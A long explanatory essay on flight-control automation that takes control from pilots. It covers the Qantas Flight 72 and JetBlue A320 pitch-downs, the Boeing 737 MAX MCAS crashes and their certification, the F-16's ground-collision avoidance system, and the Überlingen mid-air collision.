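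At 12:42:27 the nose dropped, reaching 8.4° below level. The captain pulled back at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It fell 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in total before he could begin to climb. In the second event, at 12:45:08, the nose reached 3.5° below level and the aircraft lost 400 feet. According to Airbus's simulations, the pilots' inputs did not affect pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first event and 2.8 seconds in the second.

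The flight computers' cross-checks ended the danger of another pitch-down as severe as the first. Each computer calculates its commands twice, on separate channels that sample the sensors at slightly different moments, and the false angle-of-attack data made the two results disagree. After the second pitch-down, these disagreements had disqualified enough computers from full control that the system switched to alternate law, a mode without stall protection.

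The crew could not be sure that the aircraft would not pitch down again. They called the airline's engineers by satellite phone and, on their advice, switched off one flight computer, but the false warnings continued. The captain flew by hand to Learmonth, a remote airport in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down. The ATSB judged the crew's response timely and appropriate. The crew could not have prevented the injuries, most of which happened before the sidestick worked again.

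### Who was hurt

Of the 315 people aboard, at least 119 were injured. Hospitals treated 53 of them and admitted 12. Nobody died.

The flight recorder registered a vertical acceleration of −0.8 g near the aircraft's centre of gravity. To people in the cabin, this felt as if gravity had reversed at four-fifths of its usual strength, and the effect was probably stronger at the back. Those without seat belts hit the ceiling and then fell onto seats, armrests or the floor. Five of them were admitted to hospital with spinal injuries.

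At least 60 passengers were sitting with their belts unfastened. Among people whose position the investigators could establish, 7% of those wearing belts needed hospital treatment, compared with 32% of those seated without belts and 52% of those who were not seated. These percentages are probably too high because the investigators sought out passengers who had been to hospital. The difference between the groups is still convincing, since at least 36 of the 50 injured people who were seated without belts had struck overhead fittings. Some people wearing belts still had whiplash or were hit by flying objects or other passengers.

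The seat-belt sign was off, the flight had been smooth and the meal was over. Cabin crew had told passengers to keep their belts fastened whenever they were seated, but 13 of the 98 passengers who answered a questionnaire thought they needed them only for take-off and landing or when the sign was on. Eleven of those 13 were sitting with their belts unfastened when the aircraft first pitched down.

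### Why testing missed the gap

Airbus had introduced the flaw while correcting another one. It had planned to use the filter from the earlier A320 on the A330 and the related four-engined A340. During a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on the right side of an A340 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct readings from the left sensor. Airbus then redesigned the filter and added the 1.2-second holding period.

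The protection function's safety analysts had foreseen the danger. Their assessment lists a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" as a possible result of a false angle of attack. They therefore knew how much authority the function had, unlike those who assessed the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down function. But they missed a way for the protection function to go wrong. They calculated that two air-data units would have to fail together, and believed that the filter could cope with any failure of a single unit.

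Airbus knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. Northrop Grumman, which made the air-data units, had not included repeated spikes in its analysis of how the units might fail. Engineers choose tests largely to confirm stated requirements and to test for failures that someone has already imagined, so nobody had a reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. European regulators told the ATSB that a certifying authority would not normally look closely at a change like this one.

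The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the gap by working through every kind of input in each of the filter's modes, especially at the transitions between modes. That would be a huge task for a whole flight-control system but reasonable for a small change to a critical function. Simple additions would also have helped, such as a check that the angle of attack was plausible given the aircraft's pitch. The ATSB cautioned that this was hindsight, since each extra check adds complexity and may introduce errors, as the 1991 redesign had.

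### How rare it was

Flight 72 is the only known case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340 up to 2009, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. European rules class an uncommanded pitch-down of this kind as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", and allow a rate of no more than 10⁻⁷ per hour. The ATSB concluded that the design met this requirement.

However, one event is a weak basis for estimating a rate. It is statistically compatible with a true rate from about one in a billion hours to one in five million, and the upper end of that range would fail the requirement. Airbus had also set a stricter target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the design had met that target, the chance of at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been under 3%.

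The "hazardous" rating depends on the altitude and phase of flight in which the failure can happen. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, which is long enough for the computers to reject a faulty unit. The high-speed function does not work on approach. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude. A false pitch-down was therefore very unlikely to fly an A330 into the ground.

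A system can stay within its permitted failure rate and still take an action it was not permitted to take. Airbus designed the protection, and regulators certified it, to lower the nose of an aircraft close to stalling. Flight 72 was in level cruise at an angle of attack of about 2°, but its computers acted as they should have for an aircraft at 26°. The deviation therefore came from incorrect information about the aircraft's state.

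### What changed

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with a unit that behaved this way. On 27 December 2008 the fault appeared on another Qantas A330, whose crew followed the procedure and returned to Perth without a pitch-down. That is weak evidence for the procedure, because the unit from Flight 72 had also sent out spikes for half an hour in September 2006, before the procedure existed, without affecting the same aircraft's flight path.

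The permanent fix was a new filter, which the ATSB was confident would prevent the same type of accident. Airbus also found weaknesses, none of them significant, in how the computers handled several other measurements. Northrop Grumman said it would improve the units' self-tests, but it could do little more because nobody had established what triggered the fault, which had occurred three times in 128 million hours of use. Investigators considered software bugs and electromagnetic interference unlikely triggers. They could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, and they warned that such strikes were a continuing risk to aircraft electronics.

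### The JetBlue pitch-down of 2025

That risk came up again on 30 October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in cruise without any command from its pilots. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, which summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report of 29 January 2026, the aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air, and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa, where 15 people went to hospital, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025). Technicians traced the fault to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll, and replaced it.

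The JetBlue incident appears to have had a different cause from Flight 72. The Qantas computers were working as designed on false data from outside, while the evidence suggests that the JetBlue flight computer was itself faulty. The A320 also could not have repeated the Qantas failure exactly, because its filter has no holding period. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation bureau, says the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and likely occurred during a switchover between ELACs. The autopilot then corrected it, whereas on Flight 72 the captain had to make the recovery himself.

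Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the ELACs. This led to a mass grounding in November 2025 while airlines modified the software, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. The regulators' directive also barred airlines from refitting an affected ELAC to an aircraft they had already modified.

Three passengers have since sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computers. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their lawyers question the radiation theory because the French notice mentions only a switchover from one computer to the other. The two explanations are compatible, since corrupted data could have caused the switchover. But the notice rests on early information, and Airbus said only that radiation could corrupt data, not that it had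 done so on this flight. The passengers also allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot problem across its fleet, but no court has tested this claim yet.

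## The Boeing 737 MAX: more authority than its assessors knew, 2018 and 2019

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed into a field six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both accidents a false angle-of-attack reading from one sensor triggered flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down and did so again each time the pilots corrected it. The Qantas computers had also acted on a false angle of attack, but their aircraft began to respond to the captain again within seconds.

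### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient version of the Airbus A320. It decided to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because it believed it had no time to develop a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, and the larger engines would not fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

This changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation in which they obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Engine thrust tended to raise the nose further when it was already high. In a steep, fast test turn required by the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),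 the control column also became easier to pull as the angle of attack increased, which is dangerous because a pilot can pull too far without feeling it.

Boeing tried small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem, and it then turned to software. A 737 pilot's column moves the elevators on the tail. The angle of the horizontal stabiliser, a much larger surface in front of them, sets the aircraft's balance, or *trim*. When the stabiliser moves in the nose-down direction, the pilot has to pull harder on the column to keep the nose up. The software, MCAS, used this effect to make the column feel heavier near a stall.

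MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the wing flaps retracted. When the measured angle of attack was too high, it moved the stabiliser for up to about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released them. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on each flight and switched to the other for the next one.

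### How its authority grew

In the original design, MCAS could act only when speed, angle of attack and g-force were all high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5°, because a tail surface has to move further to have the same effect in slower air. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow stall involves little g-force, so a false angle of attack reading alone could now trigger MCAS.

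The House committee took both figures from Boeing's requirements documents. The Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder data confirm the larger figure, since the first activation moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units, or about 2.5 degrees.

Several people at Boeing came close to identifying the danger. In December 2015 an employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a colleague wrongly assured another questioner that MCAS would shut down immediately if its data were faulty. That month an engineer also asked whether the repeated activations a test pilot had encountered were a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but added that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS might eventually end up with the aircraft badly out of trim. The chief project engineer, who approved the design, did not know that it relied on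 one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

Boeing was counting on pilots to stop a false activation. Its engineers had observed a typical reaction time of about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator test of the weaker version of MCAS, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in internal documents from 2015 onwards but never gave it to the FAA. In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate a false activation as severe enough to require a second sensor.

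Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. A pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column, which is the natural response to a falling nose but did not stop the 737 MAX's version.

### What the regulator was told

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but in 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also adjusts the stabiliser. They warned in their minutes that emphasising a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's main goals was for pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training.

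On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved the stronger MCAS. Later that morning Mark Forkner, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, later concluded that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned from Boeing's certification documents where MCAS got its data or how much authority it had. Boeing had not updated some of these documents after the redesign. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. The certification produced 88 papers on particular issues with the aircraft, none specifically about MCAS.

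Boeing replied that it had told regulators many times that MCAS had been extended to lower speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the new version during certification flights. The committee accepts that some communications included the new range. In a draft review after the Lion Air accident, the FAA found gaps in what it had received but no breach of the rules. It would therefore be wrong to say that Boeing hid MCAS from the FAA, but different groups there had received different pieces of information, which the panel thought made the implications hard to recognise.

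This also makes it hard to say exactly what authority the FAA had approved. Boeing's own requirements are clearer. MCAS was to "not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and was not to interfere with recovery from a dive. It violated both requirements in both accidents.

### Why two activations were enough

The 737 MAX's stabiliser can move from 0 units, its nose-down limit, to 17 units at the nose-up end, and 4 is neutral. It stood at 4.6 on the Ethiopian aircraft when MCAS first acted. Two full activations could move it by

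2 × 2.5 = 5.0 units,

which is more than the distance to the nose-down limit. With the original 0.6° it would have taken eight activations to get there.

Pilots could trim back between activations, but they did so more slowly. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second. The Ethiopian captain needed nine seconds on his switches to undo an activation of about seven seconds, so his rate was roughly

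0.27 × 7 / 9 ≈ 0.21° per second.

At about 0.21 degrees per second, a pilot has to trim continuously for about 12 seconds to undo a full activation of 2.5 degrees. If the pilot trims for only *t* seconds each time, each cycle leaves about 2.5 − 0.21*t* degrees uncorrected.

Suppose the pilot presses the switch for three seconds, which recovers 0.6°. Starting from 4.6 units, the stabiliser goes to 2.1, back to 2.7 and then to 0.2, almost at its limit. All this takes under half a minute, including the five-second pause. With the original authority of 0.6°, the same three-second press would have cancelled each activation, and the pilot could have carried on indefinitely. After the increase to 2.5°, cancelling an activation required an unusually long press.

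### Lion Air Flight 610

The Lion Air aircraft had a second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21° too high. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had miscalibrated it, and the FAA revoked the shop's certificate on the day Indonesia published its final report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Lion Air's mechanics should have caught the error when they tested the sensor on the aircraft.

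The day before the accident, another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft. After the system activated several times, they switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and continued to Jakarta. Their written report didn't mention the continuous stall warning or that they had switched off the trim, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew how serious the fault was. AVweb's *Lion Air* (2019) reports that Indonesia's investigators counted this missing documentation among the failures that led to the accident.

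On Flight 610, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft took off. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. *KNKT Reveals Factors Contributing to Lion Air Crash* (Nuralam, 2019) reported that the crew told air traffic control about flight control, altitude and airspeed problems. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

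MCAS activated more than 20 times. Twenty full activations would have moved the stabiliser by 50 units, almost three times its full range, so the captain must have been reversing nearly all of that movement. He then handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to counter the system, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The crew never switched off the electric trim. Boeing expected pilots to treat a false MCAS activation as a "runaway stabiliser", for which they had a checklist. But the checklist described continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again later. The Speed Trim system also turns the trim wheels in the cockpit during normal flight. Indonesia's investigators, whom the House committee quotes, thought a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake it for Speed Trim.

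### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

The second crew had more information than the first. On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false nose-down trim, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Both referred pilots to the runaway-stabiliser checklist, but neither mentioned MCAS. Boeing named and described MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November. Ethiopian Airlines added the directive to its flight manual.

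*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the flight second by second. The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in all.

Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5° while the right one stayed near 15°. The captain's stick shaker began, and his speed and altitude displays began to read low. He managed to engage the autopilot on his third attempt. MCAS could not act while the autopilot was on, but the autopilot was using the same false data and lowered the nose to gain speed. Meanwhile, the captain called for the flaps to be retracted. The autopilot disconnected after about half a minute, and the flaps were up a few seconds later, so MCAS could then act.

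The table shows how the stabiliser moved from that moment. The figure marked "about" is calculated from the rate of movement, and the others come from EAIB.

| Seconds after MCAS first acts | What happens | Stabiliser position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | Autopilot has disconnected | 4.6 units |
| 0–9 | MCAS, first activation | 2.1 |
| 14–16 | Captain trims nose-up | 2.3 |
| 22–29 | MCAS, second activation | about 0.4 |
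| 28–37 | Captain trims nose-up and interrupts MCAS | 2.3 |
| 38 | Crew switch off electric trim | 2.3 |
| 43 | MCAS commands a third movement, without effect | 2.3 |
| 191 | Electric trim is on again; two short nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 201–206 | MCAS, fourth activation | 1.0 |

The first officer twice suggested switching off the electric trim, and the captain agreed. This was the central step of the published procedure, and it stopped MCAS, but it also cut off the pilots' electric trim. The stabiliser was still 2.3 units further nose-down than when the trouble began. The procedure relied on the pilots to bring it back with a wheel beside their seats, which moves the stabiliser through cables.

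The aircraft was by then flying at 332 knots, and it exceeded its limit of 340 knots about 40 seconds later. At such speeds the air presses hard on a badly trimmed tail, and pulling the control column adds to the load because the elevators push against the stabiliser. A pilot may then be unable to turn the trim wheel. The first officer tried for a few seconds and reported that it was not working.

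The engines had stayed close to take-off power for most of the flight, partly because false sensor data had left the automatic throttle without valid commands. The crew got no explicit alert, only a label reading "ARM" where they would normally have seen "N1", a small example of the silence that Woods and Sarter described. Either pilot could still have pulled the thrust levers back by hand.

For two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up with an average pull of 94 pounds (43 kg). The captain then said that the pitch was not enough and told the first officer to "put them up". The voice recorder picked up a click that sounded like the trim switches being turned back on. The pilots made two short nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time. The recording ended 23 seconds later, with the aircraft pointing more than 40° below the horizon at about 500 knots.

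### Could the pilots have recovered?

The recorder data suggest that recovery was physically possible. The captain's nine-second input stopped the second activation and raised the nose. Another 11 seconds or so would have brought the stabiliser back to 4.6 units, because

2.3 / 0.21 ≈ 11.

MCAS could not act while the pilot was trimming or for five seconds afterwards, so there was time to switch off the electric trim while the aircraft was in balance. The crew had a similar chance when they restored power to the electric trim near the end, although at a much higher speed. Less thrust would also have made the trim wheel easier to turn. Pilots following the checklist for unreliable airspeed are supposed to disconnect the automatic throttle and set the thrust themselves, but this crew did not carry out the checklist.

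But during stall, ground-proximity and overspeed warnings, the crew would have had to work out that long trim inputs were essential, that MCAS would wait five seconds before moving the stabiliser again, and that they might be unable to turn the trim wheel if they cut power to the trim motor too early. The captain was already pulling on the column, but his first trim input came 14 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser. Boeing's typical figure for this response was four seconds, and its test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator.

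Only three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation in airline service. One survived, with the help of a third pilot. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would succeed, but a design that depends on pilots to prevent a crash is safe only if almost all of them succeed. The fact that a crew could have recovered is therefore a poor defence of the design, even if it is reasonable to say that recovery was physically possible on Flight 302. The crew's handling is best treated as a contributory factor, as is the way Boeing and the FAA had prepared crews for the fault.

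### The dispute over cause

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air accident, covering the design of MCAS, the lack of information for pilots, crew coordination, and maintenance (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (Karmini and Mason, 2019) lists aircraft design first among the findings and also reports that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction. Boeing (2019) commended the committee's work in a statement.

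Ethiopia's investigators reached a narrower conclusion. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes their probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", set off by false sensor data. They also called the activation unrecoverable, which is hard to reconcile with the captain's nine-second input. Africanews (2022) reported that Amdeye Ayalew, who led the investigation, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS early.

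The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had taken part in the investigation, objected to the Ethiopians' final report and published its comments itself (NTSB, 2022) because the report had left them out. The board agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but it wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and thrust. In further comments (NTSB, 2023), it again complained that human performance had received too little attention. The BEA, the French bureau that had read out the flight recorders, also thought the Ethiopians had neglected the crew's actions, and said so in its *Safety Investigation into the Accident to the Boeing 737 Registered ET-AVJ* (2023). Flightradar24 called these separate publications highly unusual. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, also thought the Ethiopians should have explored why the crew failed to take effective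 action, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

The two sides also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB believed a bird had struck it. The EAIB suspected an electrical fault, partly because the aircraft had a history of electrical problems and airport staff had found no dead bird. That is weak evidence against a bird strike. The cause matters little for judging the design, because no single sensor failure should bring down an airliner.

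None of these bodies was entirely detached. The Ethiopian bureau answers to the transport ministry of the state that owns the airline, and the NTSB represented the United States, where Boeing builds its aircraft. France is home to Airbus, so the French bureau has less reason to protect Boeing, and its criticism of the Ethiopian analysis deserves some weight.

The House committee blamed the crashes on a combination of faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient" oversight by the FAA. Boeing's executives at first suggested that the pilots had not fully followed procedures. But in November 2021 the company accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed on Flight 302 and agreed not to blame the pilots or the airline.

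### Grounding and prosecution

No one with the authority to ground the fleet did so in the more than four months between the accidents. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals were still valid. After the second accident, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA was the last to do so, on 13 March 2019, and kept it on the ground for 20 months. By January 2020 Boeing had estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

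A year later the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. It deferred the prosecution in return for $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual charged, in March 2022. In 2024 the department decided Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas rejected the terms, and the department made a new deal without a guilty plea. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, writing that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but he had no power to refuse it.

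### The redesign

The new MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5° with the flaps up, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. The sensor error was about 21° on the Lion Air aircraft and reached 59° on the Ethiopian one, so the comparison would have kept MCAS from acting on either flight.

Two sensors can show that they disagree but not which of them is right. That is enough for MCAS, because an airliner hardly ever needs it and can fly safely without it. Both sensors could still be wrong by a similar amount, as the two on the right side of an A340 were in Airbus's test flight of 1991. Boeing therefore made two further changes that do not depend on detecting the fault. MCAS now acts only once each time the measured angle of attack becomes too high, so its movements cannot add up while a false reading persists. Boeing also limited the size of the movement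 so that pilots can always climb by pulling on the column alone.

The FAA also required simulator training for pilots before they flew the aircraft again, which Boeing had spent years trying to avoid.

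## When overriding the pilot saves lives: the F-16's ground-collision system

MCAS and the Qantas A330's stall protection took control from pilots who would have been safer without them. By contrast, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighter is approved to override the pilot and has saved at least a dozen lives by doing so. It pulls the aircraft up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted.

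Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain so much blood from a pilot's brain that he faints, which is called G-induced loss of consciousness. A pilot may also lose track of which way is up in cloud or darkness, or pull out of a dive too late because he is concentrating on a target. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), a page from DVIDS, the US military's media service, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

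The Air Force had a working version of the system in the early 1990s but halted the programme. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the decision relied on accident data that Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found unusable when he reviewed it in 2003. The data included accident counts but not the flying hours needed to calculate rates. Mapes added the hours and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred when pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all. The F-16 fleet began receiving the system a decade later.

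### How it takes control and gives it back

Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, and Shapiro describe the sequence:

1. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its position and motion.
2. It builds a profile of the ground from a digital terrain map stored on board.
3. It compares the two continuously and leaves the pilot alone while the path clears the ground.
4. When the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times his normal weight.
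5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

The prediction has to allow for the height a diving aircraft loses while it rolls and pulls up. Shapiro adds that the system prompts the pilot to act before it takes over. The pilot can also override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

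### Three requirements, in order

The designers gave the system three requirements and ranked them. Shapiro gives the definitions.

The system's first requirement is to *do no harm*. Even to prevent a crash, it must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. This restricts how it may manoeuvre.

The second priority is *do not interfere*. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, fight other aircraft and fly in close formation. All of these can look like the start of a crash, so this priority restricts when the system may act.

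*Prevent collisions* comes last, although it is the reason the system exists. It allows Auto GCAS to take control only for that purpose, not to correct a pilot's navigation or improve his tactics.

FAA's *GCAS Introduction* explains the surprising order by noting that pilots turn off an automatic system that constantly interferes with them, which leaves them unprotected. Unnecessary pull-ups could also endanger a pilot by distracting or disorienting him. The ranking implies that in a doubtful case the system should leave the pilot in control, even though he may crash.

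### Why it waits until the last moment

Aviation Today (2018) reports that the system takes over only after the point at which a conscious pilot who had his bearings would have reacted. The timing is very tight. In April 2018 an F-16 pilot practising for an air show in Nevada stopped making deliberate control inputs during a steep dive. U.S. Air Force investigators found that he was then descending at 38,500 feet per minute, or about 640 feet per second, and their figures put him roughly 3,500 feet above the ground. Below 2,300 feet a safe recovery was impossible. He therefore had

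(3,500 − 2,300) / 640 ≈ 1.9 seconds

in which to start pulling up. He pulled back on the stick at about 400 feet and was killed. The figures are useful for showing the timing of a real dive, but they are not evidence of how well Auto GCAS works.

Two hypothetical systems guard pilots who dive at this rate. The early one takes control eight seconds before impact, and the late one waits until the aircraft is 100 feet above the last point at which it can recover.

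| Height above ground | Time to impact | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 feet | 8.0 seconds | The early system takes over |
| 3,200 feet | 5.0 seconds | An alert pilot starts his planned pull-up |
| 2,400 feet | 3.75 seconds | The late system takes over if nobody has pulled up |
| 2,300 feet | 3.6 seconds | Last point of recovery |

Both systems save an unconscious pilot, but the early one also overrides an alert pilot on every dive, which the late one never does. Because it waits, the late system leaves a margin of only 100 feet, or 0.16 seconds, so it may act too late if the terrain map is wrong by 150 feet. How long designers can let it wait therefore depends on how accurate their predictions are.

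A stronger pull-up also lets the system wait longer. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan estimates that at one point in the dive, an immediate 7 g pull would have used about 2,000 feet of altitude, and a 4 g pull 3,500 to 4,000 feet. At that aircraft's rate of descent, the difference is two to three seconds. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study for the FAA, reports that an automatic recovery should pull about as hard as a pilot would to avoid unwanted activations.

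### A student who lost consciousness

On 5 May 2016 a foreign student pilot with the call sign Ocho was training with the Arizona Air National Guard. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, was flying a second F-16. Ocho rolled into a hard turn while watching his instructor's aircraft. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) puts the turn at up to 8.4 g. Ocho told Thuloweit that his vision usually narrowed gradually under such forces, but that day he fainted without warning.

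Ocho's aircraft fell from 17,000 feet with its engine in full afterburner and its nose 55° below the horizon. O'Sullivan told him three times to recover. By Shapiro's account, Ocho was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright and began to climb. It had dropped below 4,400 feet before it levelled off.

Ocho woke to his instructor's voice, was confused for about a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled back on the stick. Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery, and his pull added to it. O'Sullivan could not tell at first whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft. They worked it out afterwards from the head-up display recording.

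Any "save" depends on a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. That judgment is fairly safe here, because the system starts at about the last moment its own recovery will work, and Ocho was still unconscious or confused then. A pilot who pulls harder than 5 g can start slightly later, but Ocho would have had very little time.

### The record

Lockheed Martin's page gives the highest count, 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved since late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because one is newer. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes another save, of an F-22 in June 2020. It also reports that all active F-22s, nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As and about two-thirds of its F-16s had the system. According to Shapiro,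 the Air Force had predicted that Auto GCAS would save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Lockheed Martin's count already exceeds that number.

In testing that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups are treated as a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560. Real emergencies may also differ from the dives that test pilots set up. AFRL, a developer of the system, estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind.

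The published counts have no denominator, the same fault Mapes found in the old accident data. They include saves but not the times the system acted too late, failed to act, or acted without need. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included people who had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, write that some unwanted activations are expected on military aircraft. Thuloweit mentions that Air Force testers were working on fixes for problems found in service, but doesn't describe them. The evidence that the system saves lives is therefore much better than the evidence on how often it fails or interferes.

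The F-16 that crashed in Michigan in December 2020 did not have Auto GCAS. The pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and dived into a forest. His aircraft had only a warning function, which relied on a radar altimeter in the belly. The altimeter could not measure height while the aircraft was tilted so steeply, so investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no warning from it. Auto GCAS might not have saved him either, because it works from a stored map and needs the aircraft's position, and he had been trying to fix a satellite-navigation fault.

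### Überlingen: one crew obeys the machine, the other the controller

Airliners carry a system for a related danger, collision with another aircraft. When two aircraft converge, their Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) units exchange signals and select opposite manoeuvres, so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. In its usual form, TCAS does not control the aircraft, and the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

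On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev carried 69 people, most of them children, and the Boeing carried two pilots. A controller in Zurich was handling two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of his conflict-warning system. He noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend.

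Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out the instruction to climb, but an instructor in the cockpit answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the TCAS instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after TCAS issued its instructions, killing all 71 people on board.

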